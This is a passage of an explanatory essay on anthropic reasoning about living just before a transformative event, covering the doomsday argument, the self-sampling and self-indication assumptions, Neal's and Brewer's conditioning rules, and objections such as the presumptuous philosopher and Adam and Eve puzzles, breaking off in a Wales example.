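# Anthropic reasoning about living just before a transformative event

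## What your own position in history can tell you

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the world from the fact that you exist and from where and when you live. The physicist Brandon Carter started the modern discussion in 1974 with his anthropic principle, which says that people can expect to observe only conditions that allow them to exist. Cosmologists have used it to explain why physical constants take values that permit life. Philosophers have applied the same kind of reasoning to human history, and much of their vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic bias* (2002). Among other things, they have tried to make sense of the situation of people who think they live shortly before a transformative event. The event might be human extinction, the start of expansion into space, or the technological singularity, a hypothesised rapid transformation of the world by self-improving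 machines that exceed human intelligence.

Many people believe they are living just before a transformative event. Nearly a third of a national sample of 1,409 Americans said that the world will end within their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a University of British Columbia account of research done there. Some philosophers hold a related but more hopeful belief. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He meant that if humanity acts wisely in the next few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period and could then spread through the galaxy.

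Suppose Parfit is right about the galaxy. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, estimates how many people that would mean. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, so even at a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion people are still to come. If their descendants settle a tenth of one per cent of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with the same numbers around each, the total reaches a trillion trillion. Bostrom puts the number of humans so far at about 60 billion, which would be about one in 17 trillion of all the people who will ever live. The few generations just before the great change would be an even smaller fraction, yet a great many people believe they belong to those generations.

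Jaan Tallinn, an entrepreneur who helped to create Skype, says in *Why Now?* (2012) that he first felt incredibly lucky to live in the era when the whole universe might transform. Then he thought of some advice about lotteries. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should assume they have misunderstood the rules.

### Three ways to remove the coincidence

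In what is known as the doomsday argument, the philosopher John Leslie concludes that a short future for humanity is more probable than we would otherwise have thought. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* quotes his reasoning that if humanity is going to last for millions of years and fill the galaxy, he is a very unusually early human, perhaps among the first 0.00001 per cent, but if humanity is about to die out, he is fairly typical, because population has grown so fast that a large share of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Leslie put that share at up to 30 per cent. It was closer to a tenth, with a little over 5 billion people alive when he wrote out of some 60 billion who had ever lived, but that is still large enough for his argument. Leslie says we should prefer to think of our own position as typical, and so should give an early end more weight than before. He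 stresses that this only shifts the probabilities, so someone who was extremely confident of a long future may still be fairly confident of it.

MacAskill, by contrast, thinks an argument is more likely to be flawed than correct if it concludes that you and your contemporaries are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. On this view, our time is probably not special, and the long future may be perfectly safe.

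Tallinn accepts that the future is long and that the time just before a singularity is special, but questions whether we are really living in that time. Civilisations that come after a singularity may run very many detailed simulations of the years that led up to it. If so, most people who seem to live just before a singularity are in simulations, and the experience is common.

These conclusions compete with each other. If humanity dies out next century, no descendants will be left to simulate this one, and if nothing special is happening now, there is no unusual moment for a simulation to explain. Anyone who uses the coincidence to support one conclusion has to explain why it doesn't support the others instead.

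Another, blunter response is that being early needs no explanation. In a history with a trillion trillion people, somebody has to be early, and each early person who says "I am extraordinarily early" is correct. Whether this response is adequate depends on whether finding yourself among the early people is evidence of anything, which takes some theory to answer.

### Evidence about where you are

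An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because the evidence can only exist where there is an observer to gather it. As an example of an ordinary selection effect, the statistician Radford Neal points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that a telephone poll misses the opinions of people who have no telephone. In anthropic cases, the observer's own existence or position filters the evidence. Tallinn borrows an example from Bostrom in which a driver on a motorway usually finds that the next lane is moving faster, not through bad luck but because slow lanes hold more cars and so most drivers are in them.

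The driver has self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when you are rather than what the world as a whole is like. Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) likewise distinguishes uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about your own location in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates this distinction with a map. You may have a perfect map and still not know where to put the "you are here" arrow.

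David Lewis devised an extreme case to show that knowing the facts about the world is separate from knowing your own place in it. Two gods know every fact about their world, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. But neither knows which god he is. Dates work in a similar way. A historian in the year 5000 can know everything about who lived in the twenty-first century, but she can't correctly think "it is now the twenty-first century", as people alive today can.

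To weigh any evidence, self-locating or not, the standard tool is Bayes' rule. You begin with a prior, the probability that you give to a hypothesis H before taking the evidence E into account. You then need two likelihoods: how probable E would be if H were true, and how probable it would be if H were false. The rule combines them into a posterior, your new probability for H:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

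*The Doomsday Argument* describes two identical urns, one with ten balls and the other with a million, with the balls in each numbered from 1 upwards. You choose an urn by tossing a fair coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The prior for the ten-ball urn is 1/2. The likelihood of drawing number 7 is 1/10 from that urn and one in a million from the other. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the ten-ball urn is about 99.999 per cent.

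The urn problem is easy because you drew the ball at random, which determines the likelihoods. You were not drawn at random from all humans, so applying Bayes' rule to "I live early in history" requires some other basis for the likelihood.

### Two rules for supplying the numbers

Bostrom's candidate rule is the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, under which you reason as though you were "a random sample from the set of all observers" in your reference class. Your reference class is the group of observers you treat yourself as randomly drawn from, such as all humans or all intelligent beings.

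His chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* supports the rule with a dungeon of a hundred cells, one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners and know all this, but you can't see the colour of your own cell. Most people say you should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue, and SSA gives the same answer. That answer would still seem right if the prisoners had been in their cells since the beginning of the universe, with no lottery to place them, because it depends on your ignorance rather than on chance.

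Betting gives this some support, since ninety of the hundred prisoners win if they all bet on blue. Bostrom admits that the betting argument is not enough by itself, because a rule that listed the correct colour for each prisoner by name would let all hundred win. But the prisoners know only that blue is correct for 90 per cent of them, which is not enough to pick out that rule from the countless similar ones that do no better than a coin toss.

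The dungeon is known to hold a hundred prisoners, but in arguments about the future of humanity the number of people is uncertain, and a second rule is relevant. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, says that your own existence gives you reason, other things equal, to "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist", as Bostrom puts it, over hypotheses with few. Ćirković, who rejects SIA, stresses the "other things equal" condition in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* A follower of SIA can still prefer a theory with few observers if it is simpler or fits the data better. Bostrom's wording doesn't specify how strongly to favour hypotheses with many observers, but in calculations SIA's users make the weight proportional, so a hypothesis with twice as many observers in your situation gets twice the weight.

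### One coin, two rooms

The smallest case that separates the two rules is a variant of Bostrom's Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On heads it creates one person, in room 1. On tails it creates two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2. (In Bostrom's version, the two people are created on heads, and he tells them apart by beard colour.) The rooms look the same from inside, and everyone knows the set-up. You wake in one of the rooms. How probable is heads? Later you open the door and see the number 1 on it. How probable is heads now?

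You might be any of three people: the one in room 1 after heads, the one in room 1 after tails, or the one in room 2 after tails. Under SSA, heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, which is divided equally among the people in that outcome. The person after heads therefore gets 1/2, and the two people after tails get 1/4 each. Under SIA, in its proportional form, tails gets twice the weight of heads because it has twice as many people, so each of the three possibilities has a probability of 1/3.

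| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you are in room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and you are in room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and you are in room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability of heads before you see the number | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of heads after you see "room 1" | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. You were certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads, and had a 1/2 chance of being there if it landed tails. Under SSA, the posterior for heads is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. Under SIA, it is (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

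Seeing a 1 on the door has to raise your probability for heads, whichever rule you use to reason. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* contains a short proof. If you had seen a 2, you would have known that the coin fell tails. Your probability before looking should be the weighted average of the probabilities you might have afterwards, so if seeing a 2 would lower it, seeing a 1 must raise it. Many people first answer that the probability is 1/2 both before and after looking, because the coin is fair, but the proof shows that this can't be right.

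Seeing your room number doubles the odds on heads under both SSA and SIA, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1 under SSA, and from 1 to 2 to 1 to 1 under SIA. The two differ only in whether your existence already counted as evidence about the coin. The claim that a fair coin means a 1/2 probability of heads is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when. Under SSA, the probability is 1/2 before you learn your room number, and under SIA it is 1/2 afterwards.

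Actual humans are more like someone who knows their room number from the first moment, since nobody spends a period unsure of which century it is. Bostrom answers that the ignorance need not be real. You can imagine not knowing your room number to work out how strongly being in room 1 counts as evidence about the coin, and it counts just as strongly if you always knew. The order in which you learn the facts doesn't change the final probability, provided you count each fact once, but you do have to decide which facts the initial 1/2 already includes.

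Exactly what you learn matters just as much. Suppose that instead of opening your door you hear an announcement. "There is a person in room 1" should not change your odds, because it was certain on both heads and tails. "There is a person in room 2" would establish tails. Only "*you* are in room 1" doubles the odds on heads. Responding, as in the earlier objection, that somebody has to be early means treating your place in history like the first announcement, whereas Leslie treats it like opening your door and seeing which room you are in.

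Under SSA, your belief about the coin also depends on what would have been in a room you know you are not in, and on whether that thing belongs to your reference class. Suppose that tails puts a rock in room 2 instead of the second person. You could never have found yourself being a rock, so learning that you are in room 1 is no longer evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Rocks are outside the reference class, but *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* lists gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals and posthumans as unclear cases. Suppose instead that tails creates the two people and also a chimpanzee in a third room. Once you learn that you are the person in room 1, the probability of heads is 3/4 if the chimpanzee counts and 2/3, as in the original case, if it doesn't.

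Under SIA, the probability is 1/2 either way. Neal explains that, in general, the size of the reference class cancels out because SSA divides by it and SIA multiplies by it, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence. This matters for the question of living before a transformative event because the people after the event may be very unlike the people before it.

The two-room case becomes a model of history if tails creates a million people in further rooms besides the one in room 1. Room 1 is then the present, and the other rooms are the long future. After you see the number 1, SSA gives odds of 1,000,001 to 1 in favor of heads, the world with no future, while SIA gives even odds. But a follower of SIA was already almost certain of tails before she looked at the door, with no evidence except that she exists.

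## The doomsday argument from birth rank

Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in 1983 but did not publish it. Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler, and in 1989 he published the first clear statement of it. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen also came up with it, though *The Doomsday Argument* notes that Tipler may have influenced him. Most people who hear the argument at first think something must be wrong with it, but they disagree about what. Bostrom writes in his chapter *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he has encountered over a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another.

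The argument has the same form as the two-urn problem, where drawing ball number 7 made it almost certain that you had the ten-ball urn. Here humanity is the urn, you are the ball, and the number on the ball is your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. The unknown number of balls in the urn is N, the total number of humans who will ever live.

### The calculation

Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you reason as if you had an equal chance of holding each rank from 1 to N. The likelihood of finding that your rank is k is therefore:

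P(rank k given total N) = 1/N if N is at least k, and 0 otherwise

The zero is uncontroversial, since a history with only 50 billion people has no hundred-billionth person, but the 1/N is controversial. By Bayes' rule, you divide your prior for each possible total by that total, then rescale the results to add up to one.

Bostrom compares a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion, and Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses the same pair. Suppose that these are the only possibilities and that your rank is 100 billion, a round figure somewhat above Bostrom's 60 billion. You are optimistic, so your prior for the smaller total is only 1 per cent. The posterior is:

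P(200 billion given your rank) = (0.01 / 200 billion) / (0.01 / 200 billion + 0.99 / 200 trillion) ≈ 0.91

Your initial odds for the smaller total were 1 to 99. Your rank is 1,000 times as probable if the smaller total is correct, so the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1 in favour. Any rank from first to 200-billionth would shift the odds by the same amount.

### How much depends on the prior

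Bostrom uses a prior of 5 per cent, which gives a posterior of 98 per cent. A prior of one in 1,000 gives a posterior of 50 per cent, and a prior of one in 10,000 gives 9 per cent.

The result is just as sensitive to the alternatives you consider. If the larger total is 400 billion instead of 200 trillion, a 1 per cent prior for 200 billion rises only to 2 per cent. If the larger total is the trillion trillion people of MacAskill's galactic future, even a one-in-a-billion prior for 200 billion rises above 99.9 per cent. If you keep 1 per cent for 200 billion but divide the other 99 equally between 2 trillion and 200 trillion, the posteriors are about 17 per cent for 200 billion, 82 per cent for 2 trillion and 1 per cent for 200 trillion. So the argument is much better at making an enormous future improbable than at showing that the end is near.

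A more realistic calculation spreads the prior over every possible total. One common choice is a prior proportional to 1/N, which gives the same weight to each tenfold range, so that a total between 100 billion and a trillion is as probable as one between a trillion and ten trillion. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood of 1/N makes the posterior proportional to 1/N². The chance that the total exceeds some number Z is then the area under that curve above Z, divided by the area above your own rank k:

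P(N > Z given rank k) = (∫ from Z to ∞ of dN/N²) / (∫ from k to ∞ of dN/N²) = k/Z

If Z is 20 times k, the chance is 1/20, or 5 per cent. For a rank of 100 billion, that means a 5 per cent chance that more than 2 trillion humans will ever live, and an even chance that the total will stay below 200 billion. If the population settled at 10 billion and people lived for 80 years, there would be 125 million births a year. The total would then reach 200 billion in 800 years and 2 trillion in about 15,000 years. A much smaller population could last far longer with the same number of births.

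Other priors give very different answers. The table assumes a rank of 100 billion and an upper limit of a trillion trillion people. The middle column takes into account that 100 billion people have lived but not that you are the latest of them.

| Prior proportional to | Chance of more than 2 trillion people, ignoring your rank | Chance given your rank |
|---|---|---|
| a constant (all totals equally probable) | nearly 100% | 90% |
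| 1/√N | nearly 100% | 22% |
| 1/N | 90% | 5% |
| 1/N² | 5% | 0.25% |

Learning your birth rank lowers the probability of a long future in every row. But someone who starts with the constant prior should still expect a long future, and someone who starts with the 1/N² prior already thought one unlikely before learning their rank.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who published a refutation of the argument in 1998, used the constant prior. They pointed out that you can make the expected number of humans as large as you like by including larger totals among the possibilities. Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, replies that the same trick would have reassured anyone who feared extinction during the Cuban missile crisis. He thinks the prior has to come from evidence about nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers, just as it does for people who reject the doomsday argument.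 Even in Korb and Oliver's own example, which allows totals of up to 2,048 billion and puts you at rank 60 billion, the mean total falls from 1,054 billion to 562 billion. (Bostrom gives the fall as 43 per cent rather than 47, because his starting figure of 994 billion leaves out the 60 billion people who have already lived.)

### Nobody drew us at random

The 1/N probability would be easy to accept if someone had picked you from human history by lottery. Korb and Oliver call such a draw "beyond far fetched", because your DNA could not have existed before your ancestors' DNA. Bostrom agrees about the DNA but thinks it is just another way to find out your birth rank, as his contact lenses are a way to tell that he lives after 1900. In his view, SSA is a rule about how confident to be and doesn't require a physical process that places people at random points in time.

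Leslie defends the rule with an imagined experiment that rears three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of these people and that you are female, but not which sex is in the large batch. If everyone bets that the large batch is of their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose. You would be wrong to refuse the bet on the grounds that your genes made you female whichever batch was larger.

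Leslie also points out that statisticians often use urn models where there is no urn. If Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike has had none, you can ask how often you would draw Jim's ball twenty times in a row from an urn with one ball for each driver. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Sober accepts this model because the urn represents each driver's real propensity to crash. But he thinks the doomsday urn represents nothing, because nothing has a propensity to assign people to centuries.

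Sober's requirement seems too strict, because it would also forbid the 90 per cent answer in Bostrom's dungeon of blue and red cells, which still seems right when no lottery placed the prisoners. But in both the dungeon and Leslie's two batches, the same number of people exist whichever answer is correct. These examples show that you can treat yourself as a random member of a population of known size, but not that you can do so when the size is in doubt, as it is in the doomsday argument.

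Sober also tries to test the sampling assumption. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult. Suppose the two are equally old. If his joining dates were random draws from the organisations' lifetimes, he argues, an early date would indicate a short lifetime, so the organisations that people join first should tend to fold first. He offers no data but is confident that there is no such tendency.

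Sober is probably right about that, but random sampling wouldn't produce the tendency either. If two clubs are both 50 years old, and one will last 100 years in total and the other 1,000, a random date from the first club's lifetime has a 1/2 chance of falling in its first 50 years, compared with 1/20 for the second. But among the dates within those 50 years, every year is equally probable for both clubs. Sober only compares organisations that he has already joined and that still exist, so he couldn't use the order in which he joined them to predict which will fold first. Your exact rank makes no difference in the doomsday calculation for the same reason. His test therefore fails, though he can still object that nobody has justified the 1/N.

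### People who do not exist yet

Another objection is that you can't be a random sample from a group whose later members don't exist yet. George Sowers compares our situation to counting the balls in an urn. If you have taken out seven so far and someone asks whether the urn holds ten or a million, you can say only that it holds at least seven. Sowers thinks we can likewise infer from our birth ranks only that at least 60 billion or so people will have lived, which is true whether the future is short or long. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar result, that knowing your rank only rules out smaller totals.

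In *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers that "my rank is n" is a stronger statement than "at least n people will have lived", just as seeing the number on your own door tells you more than hearing that somebody is in room 1. To test whether timing matters, he describes two dungeons with a hundred cells each. In both, a machine tosses a coin and fills the first ten cells on tails or all hundred on heads. In one dungeon, the machine creates everybody at the same time and tells them their cell numbers at midday. In the other, it creates one person a day, in order, tells that person their cell number at midday and kills them in the evening.

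The person in cell 7 of the second dungeon lives before anyone in the later cells exists. But in the morning they know neither their cell number nor what day it is, so they are just as ignorant as the people in the first dungeon. Under SSA, learning that you are in cell 7 raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 10/11 in both dungeons. Someone who accepts this in the first dungeon seems to have no reason to reject it in the second.

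In both dungeons, however, the coin has landed before anybody exists. The future of humanity may depend on chance events that haven't happened yet, and Leslie himself believes the argument is much weaker if the world is indeterministic. That may be how he could put the risk of extinction within 200 years at about 5 per cent before considering the argument and still give humanity a 70 per cent chance of colonising the galaxy. Olum suspects that Leslie's worry comes from a practical difficulty. An experimenter might have to fill rooms 1 to 10 before a coin decides whether rooms 11 to 1,000 will have anyone in them. She can't give you an equal chance of being in any of the thousand rooms, because she has to decide whether to use you now before she knows whether the later rooms will be used. Bostrom doesn't think indeterminism makes a difference.

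Bostrom has a different reason for thinking the argument inconclusive. He divides each life into observer-moments, short stretches of experience, and thinks people have some freedom to choose which of them belong in their reference class. After midday, the prisoner in cell 7 could compare themselves only with prisoners who know that they are in one of the first ten cells. A tenth of those are in cell 7 whether the coin fell heads or tails, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. If the reference class also includes all the other prisoners and the moments of ignorance in the morning, the probability of tails is 10/11 again. Bostrom considers both choices reasonable. People alive today know roughly when they live, much as the prisoner after midday knows roughly which cell they are in, so they can reject the doomsday argument without being irrational.

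Robin Hanson's *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* questions how believers in the argument set their priors. They imagine that they exist somewhere in human history but have forgotten where. They could instead imagine situations in which they might not have existed. Even if amnesia is the right starting point, they still have to decide how much they have forgotten. Someone who remembers living in a city on Earth is in a very different position from someone who can't rule out being a hunter-gatherer or a computer mind in space.

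### An early human would have been wrong

A Cro-Magnon who used the doomsday argument would have predicted far too few future humans. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* grants this but replies that a method can mislead people in exceptional positions and still work well for most people. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, 90 per cent of them will be right.

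Korb and Oliver think the track record is worse than that. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom infers that the total will be at most twice their own rank. The first 499 are wrong and the other 501 are right, which is barely better than tossing a coin. But Bostrom points out that this is the riskiest bet a believer would accept at even odds. If each person bets that the total will be at most three times their own rank, 667 are right, and if they bet on at most thirty times, 967 are right.

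Korb and Oliver also apply the argument to a single life. If you number the minutes since you first heard of the argument, and this is minute one, you should apparently expect to die before you finish reading about it. Bostrom first replies that the prior probability of dying so soon is tiny, but the argument can still raise it to a worrying level. Suppose you have a one in 20 million chance of dying within half an hour and will otherwise live another 50 years. Fifty years is nearly 900,000 times as long as half an hour, so the argument would raise your chance of imminent death to about 4 per cent.

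His second reply is better. You know that other people exist and roughly how long they live. Most moments of human life belong to people who live a long time, so finding yourself at some moment of life is evidence that your life is long. This exactly cancels the evidence for a short life that comes from the moment being early, and you are left with the ordinary medical risk.

The same cancellation can happen to the doomsday argument. Imagine a thousand planets like ours, of which ten will produce 200 billion people and 990 will produce 200 trillion. Each planet has one person with a birth rank of 100 billion. If all thousand conclude that their species will end early, ten will be right and 990 will be wrong. These thousand people are a negligible share of everyone on the planets, so their mistakes hardly affect the method's overall success rate, but their evidence is most like yours. Bostrom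 agrees that the prior probability of ending early, 1 per cent, is the right answer if the planets are real and you know the proportions. He disagrees with defenders of SIA such as Olum about whether people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who do.

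## Competing rules for learning from one's own existence

In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, the disagreement about people who might have existed changes the odds by a factor of a thousand. You start with a 1 per cent probability for the smaller total. Once you take your birth rank of 100 billion into account, SSA raises that probability to 91 per cent, while other rules leave it at 1 per cent.

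### One example under four rules

Under SIA you update twice. You first take into account that you exist, which means multiplying the prior for each total by the number of people in it. The odds for the smaller total drop from 1 to 99 to 1 to 99,000. Then you take your rank into account. It is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion, so the odds go back to 1 to 99. For any total N that is at least as large as your rank, the two steps cancel:

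prior × N × 1/N = prior

Ćirković traces this reply to Dennis Dieks, who suggested it in 1992. Tomas Kopf, Pavel Krtous and Don Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Chris Hitchcock developed the idea in 1999. Olum went further by trying to answer the objections to SIA.

Neal gets the same 1 per cent without SSA or SIA. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), requires you to condition on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists, leaving out that this person is you. Let ε be the tiny probability that the human with rank 100 billion has your memories. The likelihood is ε if the total number of humans, N, is at least 100 billion, and 0 otherwise. Both totals are large enough, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. The trillions of later people make no difference,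 because your memories include your place in history and theirs would not match.

FNC only works if you condition on everything you remember. Neal imagines an experiment with between 1 and 20 subjects, where you think each number equally probable. Every subject tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is 6.9 per cent. That is too low, because several subjects can easily get the same short sequence. Nobody else has your full memories, and the chance that one of the subjects has them is proportional to the number of subjects. Conditioning on them gives 9.5 per cent, the same answer you get by reasoning that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

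Neal briefly mentions a rule that puts back what FNC leaves out. Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman develop it in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* as full indexical conditioning, or FIC. It multiplies the probability that someone with your memories exists by the probability that this person, out of all N people in the reference class, is the one selected:

P(you exist and are selected) = ε × 1/N if N is at least your rank, and 0 otherwise

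ε is the same for both totals, but 1/N is 1,000 times as large for 200 billion as for 200 trillion, so the posterior is again 91 per cent. As under SSA, the selection doesn't have to be a physical lottery. Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a computer program to draw conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will use the program.

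### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have two theories left, and the evidence supports them equally. One theory implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher says the experiment is unnecessary because his own existence makes the larger cosmos a trillion times as probable as the smaller one.

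Dieks himself made much the same complaint in 1992. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2018) quotes his warning that with such a principle "armchair philosophizing would suffice for deciding between cosmological models". Under such a principle, we would be certain that the universe is infinite before making any astronomical observations.

In the doomsday argument your birth rank cancels the effect of SIA, but the philosopher doesn't know his rank among all the observers in the cosmos. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the doomsday argument works even for someone who doesn't know their rank, and that this helps defenders of SIA answer Bostrom. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, sides with Bostrom and argues that Monton's argument fails.

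Olum accepts that the philosopher is right, provided the two theories were about equally probable beforehand. If a single agreed theory implied that universes of both sizes exist, everyone would expect to be in one of the large ones, and he thinks the same reasoning applies when only one of the two exists. But he also suggests that the theories may not start out equally probable. Suppose a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises you ten tomorrow. If you refuse, you presumably think the chance of being paid is below 10 per cent. If you would still refuse when the promise is ten million dollars, you must think the chance is below one in ten million. Your confidence has to fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum says that perhaps a theory's initial probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

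Bostrom and Ćirković reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that scientists prefer simple theories, not small universes. Most cosmologists are comfortable with an infinite universe. They also change the story so that Olum's suggestion no longer helps. The two theories now agree on the size of the cosmos, but one implies a trillion times as many observers per unit of space. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to one thousand on this crowded theory, and the experiment favours the other one. The chance that the experiment misled everybody is one in a million. But he started with odds of a trillion to one in favour of the crowded theory, so he still favours it by a million to one and accepts the same bet on a second experiment.

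Olum could answer by penalising theories for the number of observers rather than for the size of the universe. But that penalty would cancel SIA completely, and the doomsday argument would return. I think this objection succeeds against Olum's attempt to soften the result, though he can still accept the philosopher's conclusion.

Under SIA, a theory can also make a successful prediction and end up no more likely than its rival. Leslie's example is L. S. Marochnik's theory that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose that, before applying SIA, you consider this and the theory that planets are everywhere equally plausible, and then discover that the Sun is at the right distance. Under SIA, the discovery only brings you back to even odds, even though it seems to support Marochnik's theory strongly, because you already favoured the theory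 with planets everywhere, which implies far more observers. Olum admits that this is quite counterintuitive.

FNC has similar results. Brewer and colleagues consider someone who has spent her life in a jail cell and wants to know how often life arises on suitable planets. Her prior gives the same weight to each tenfold range of probabilities. Under FNC, her existence should make her 99.9 per cent certain that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under FIC, extra observers make her existence more probable but her selection less probable. With M observers, these probabilities are εM and 1/M, so their product is ε whatever M is. She learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce somebody.

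Neal defends FNC by distinguishing theories that differ in how densely observers occur from theories that differ in the size of the universe. He thinks it is correct to prefer the theory with the denser population, so he would side with the philosopher in the second story. He thinks no clear conclusion is possible about the first story. He also limits FNC to universes that are unlikely to contain two people with exactly the same memories. In a much larger universe, someone would almost certainly have your memories whichever theory was true. FNC then wouldn't favor any theory over another, but you also couldn't learn anything about the universe from your memories of experiments.

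| Rule | Probability of 200 billion humans, given your rank | Probability of the smaller cosmos in Bostrom's first story |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting all humans or all observers | 91% | 50% |
| SIA | 1% | one in a trillion |
| FNC, if exact copies of you are improbable | 1% | one in a trillion |
| FIC, counting all humans or all observers | 91% | 50% |

None of the four rules gives the answer that most people would want in both columns.

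### Adam, Eve and the 1/N

Bostrom also devised some of the best-known problems for SSA. In one, Adam and Eve are the first two humans, and they know that if Eve has a child they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry about pregnancy, because if Eve conceives, they will turn out to be the first two of billions of people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. If she doesn't, they are the only two people there will ever be. If the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half and a child would lead to 2 billion people in total, SSA with all humans in the reference class reduces that chance to about one in a billion.

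In another version, Adam wants dinner without hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in a million, and a child would again lead to 2 billion people, SSA makes the deer's arrival a thousand times as probable as its absence, so Adam can expect the deer to come. SIA cancels these effects, and Bostrom and Ćirković concede that this is probably the best thing about it.

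Ćirković discusses a version with a world government. Astronomers give a 90 per cent chance that a nearby burst of gamma rays will damage human settlements. The government resolves that if the burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the number of people who will ever live by, say, 1,000. The odds of a burst then fall from 9 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1,000, or just under 1 per cent. Olum points out that the same plan would work equally well for a supernova that has already exploded but whose light hasn't reached us, so a plan made today would change the probability of something in the past.

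Ćirković replies that this involves no contradiction. Time travel is paradoxical if the traveller can kill his own ancestor, because the effect would then remove its own cause, and nothing in the gamma-ray story does that. He is right, but a consistent belief can still be unreasonable. The astronomers based their 90 per cent figure on how stars behave, and it is hard to see why a plan to build colonies should make them revise it.

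Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, shows that these results have little to do with the beginning or end of history being special. In his parable, a student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that 109 billion have been born so far, and that it would be a strange coincidence to live at the exact centre of history. The student can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the number still to come differs from 109 billion by more than about a tenth, which allows for anything from zero to countless trillions outside that range. This reasoning is as good as the more familiar argument that we are unlikely to live near the beginning or end of history, and the same kind of argument works for any other point.

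Lacki then turns to Bayes' rule. Suppose you knew only how many places you were from the midpoint of history. Any particular distance would be less probable in a larger population, so Bayes' rule would still weight each possible total N by 1/N. The doomsday argument depends entirely on this factor, which is not specific to birth ranks. If your reference class contains all observers, the factor also counts against aliens, large universes and anything else that adds minds. The hypothesis that makes your own experiences most probable is that you are the only conscious being. Brewer and colleagues accept that FIC has this consequence too, although they regard the evidence as weak.

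A prior against solipsism can outweigh the 1/N factor when N is small, but Lacki notes that in some cases the factor is greater than 10^40. If astronomers reported a civilisation spread across a galaxy, and you gave even a one-in-a-billion chance to a hoax, you would have to conclude that it was a hoax. Lacki sees this as the presumptuous philosopher's mistake in the opposite direction. He also criticises SIA, because nobody starts out thinking that a galactic future is 10^20 times as probable as extinction in 2100 and then revises this to even odds on learning that the year is 2021.

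Lacki proposes that evidence about who and where you are should not count directly for or against a physical theory. You work out what to believe about the theory from each position you might occupy, then use that evidence to weight the answers. On this approach, you can't apply the doomsday argument to your own species, though an outsider who measured the age of a randomly chosen member of a population could still use it.

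### Wales, *Homo sapiens* and the size of the class

Under SSA, you can avoid many of these results by choosing a narrower reference class, but then your choice of class determines what you should believe. Brewer and colleagues argue that FIC doesn't have this problem, because the choice makes no difference to substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question.

Their first example is Alice, who was born in Wales and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. If her reference class is the people of both countries, FIC gives a likelihood proportional to:

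N(Wales) / [N(Wales) + N(USA)]

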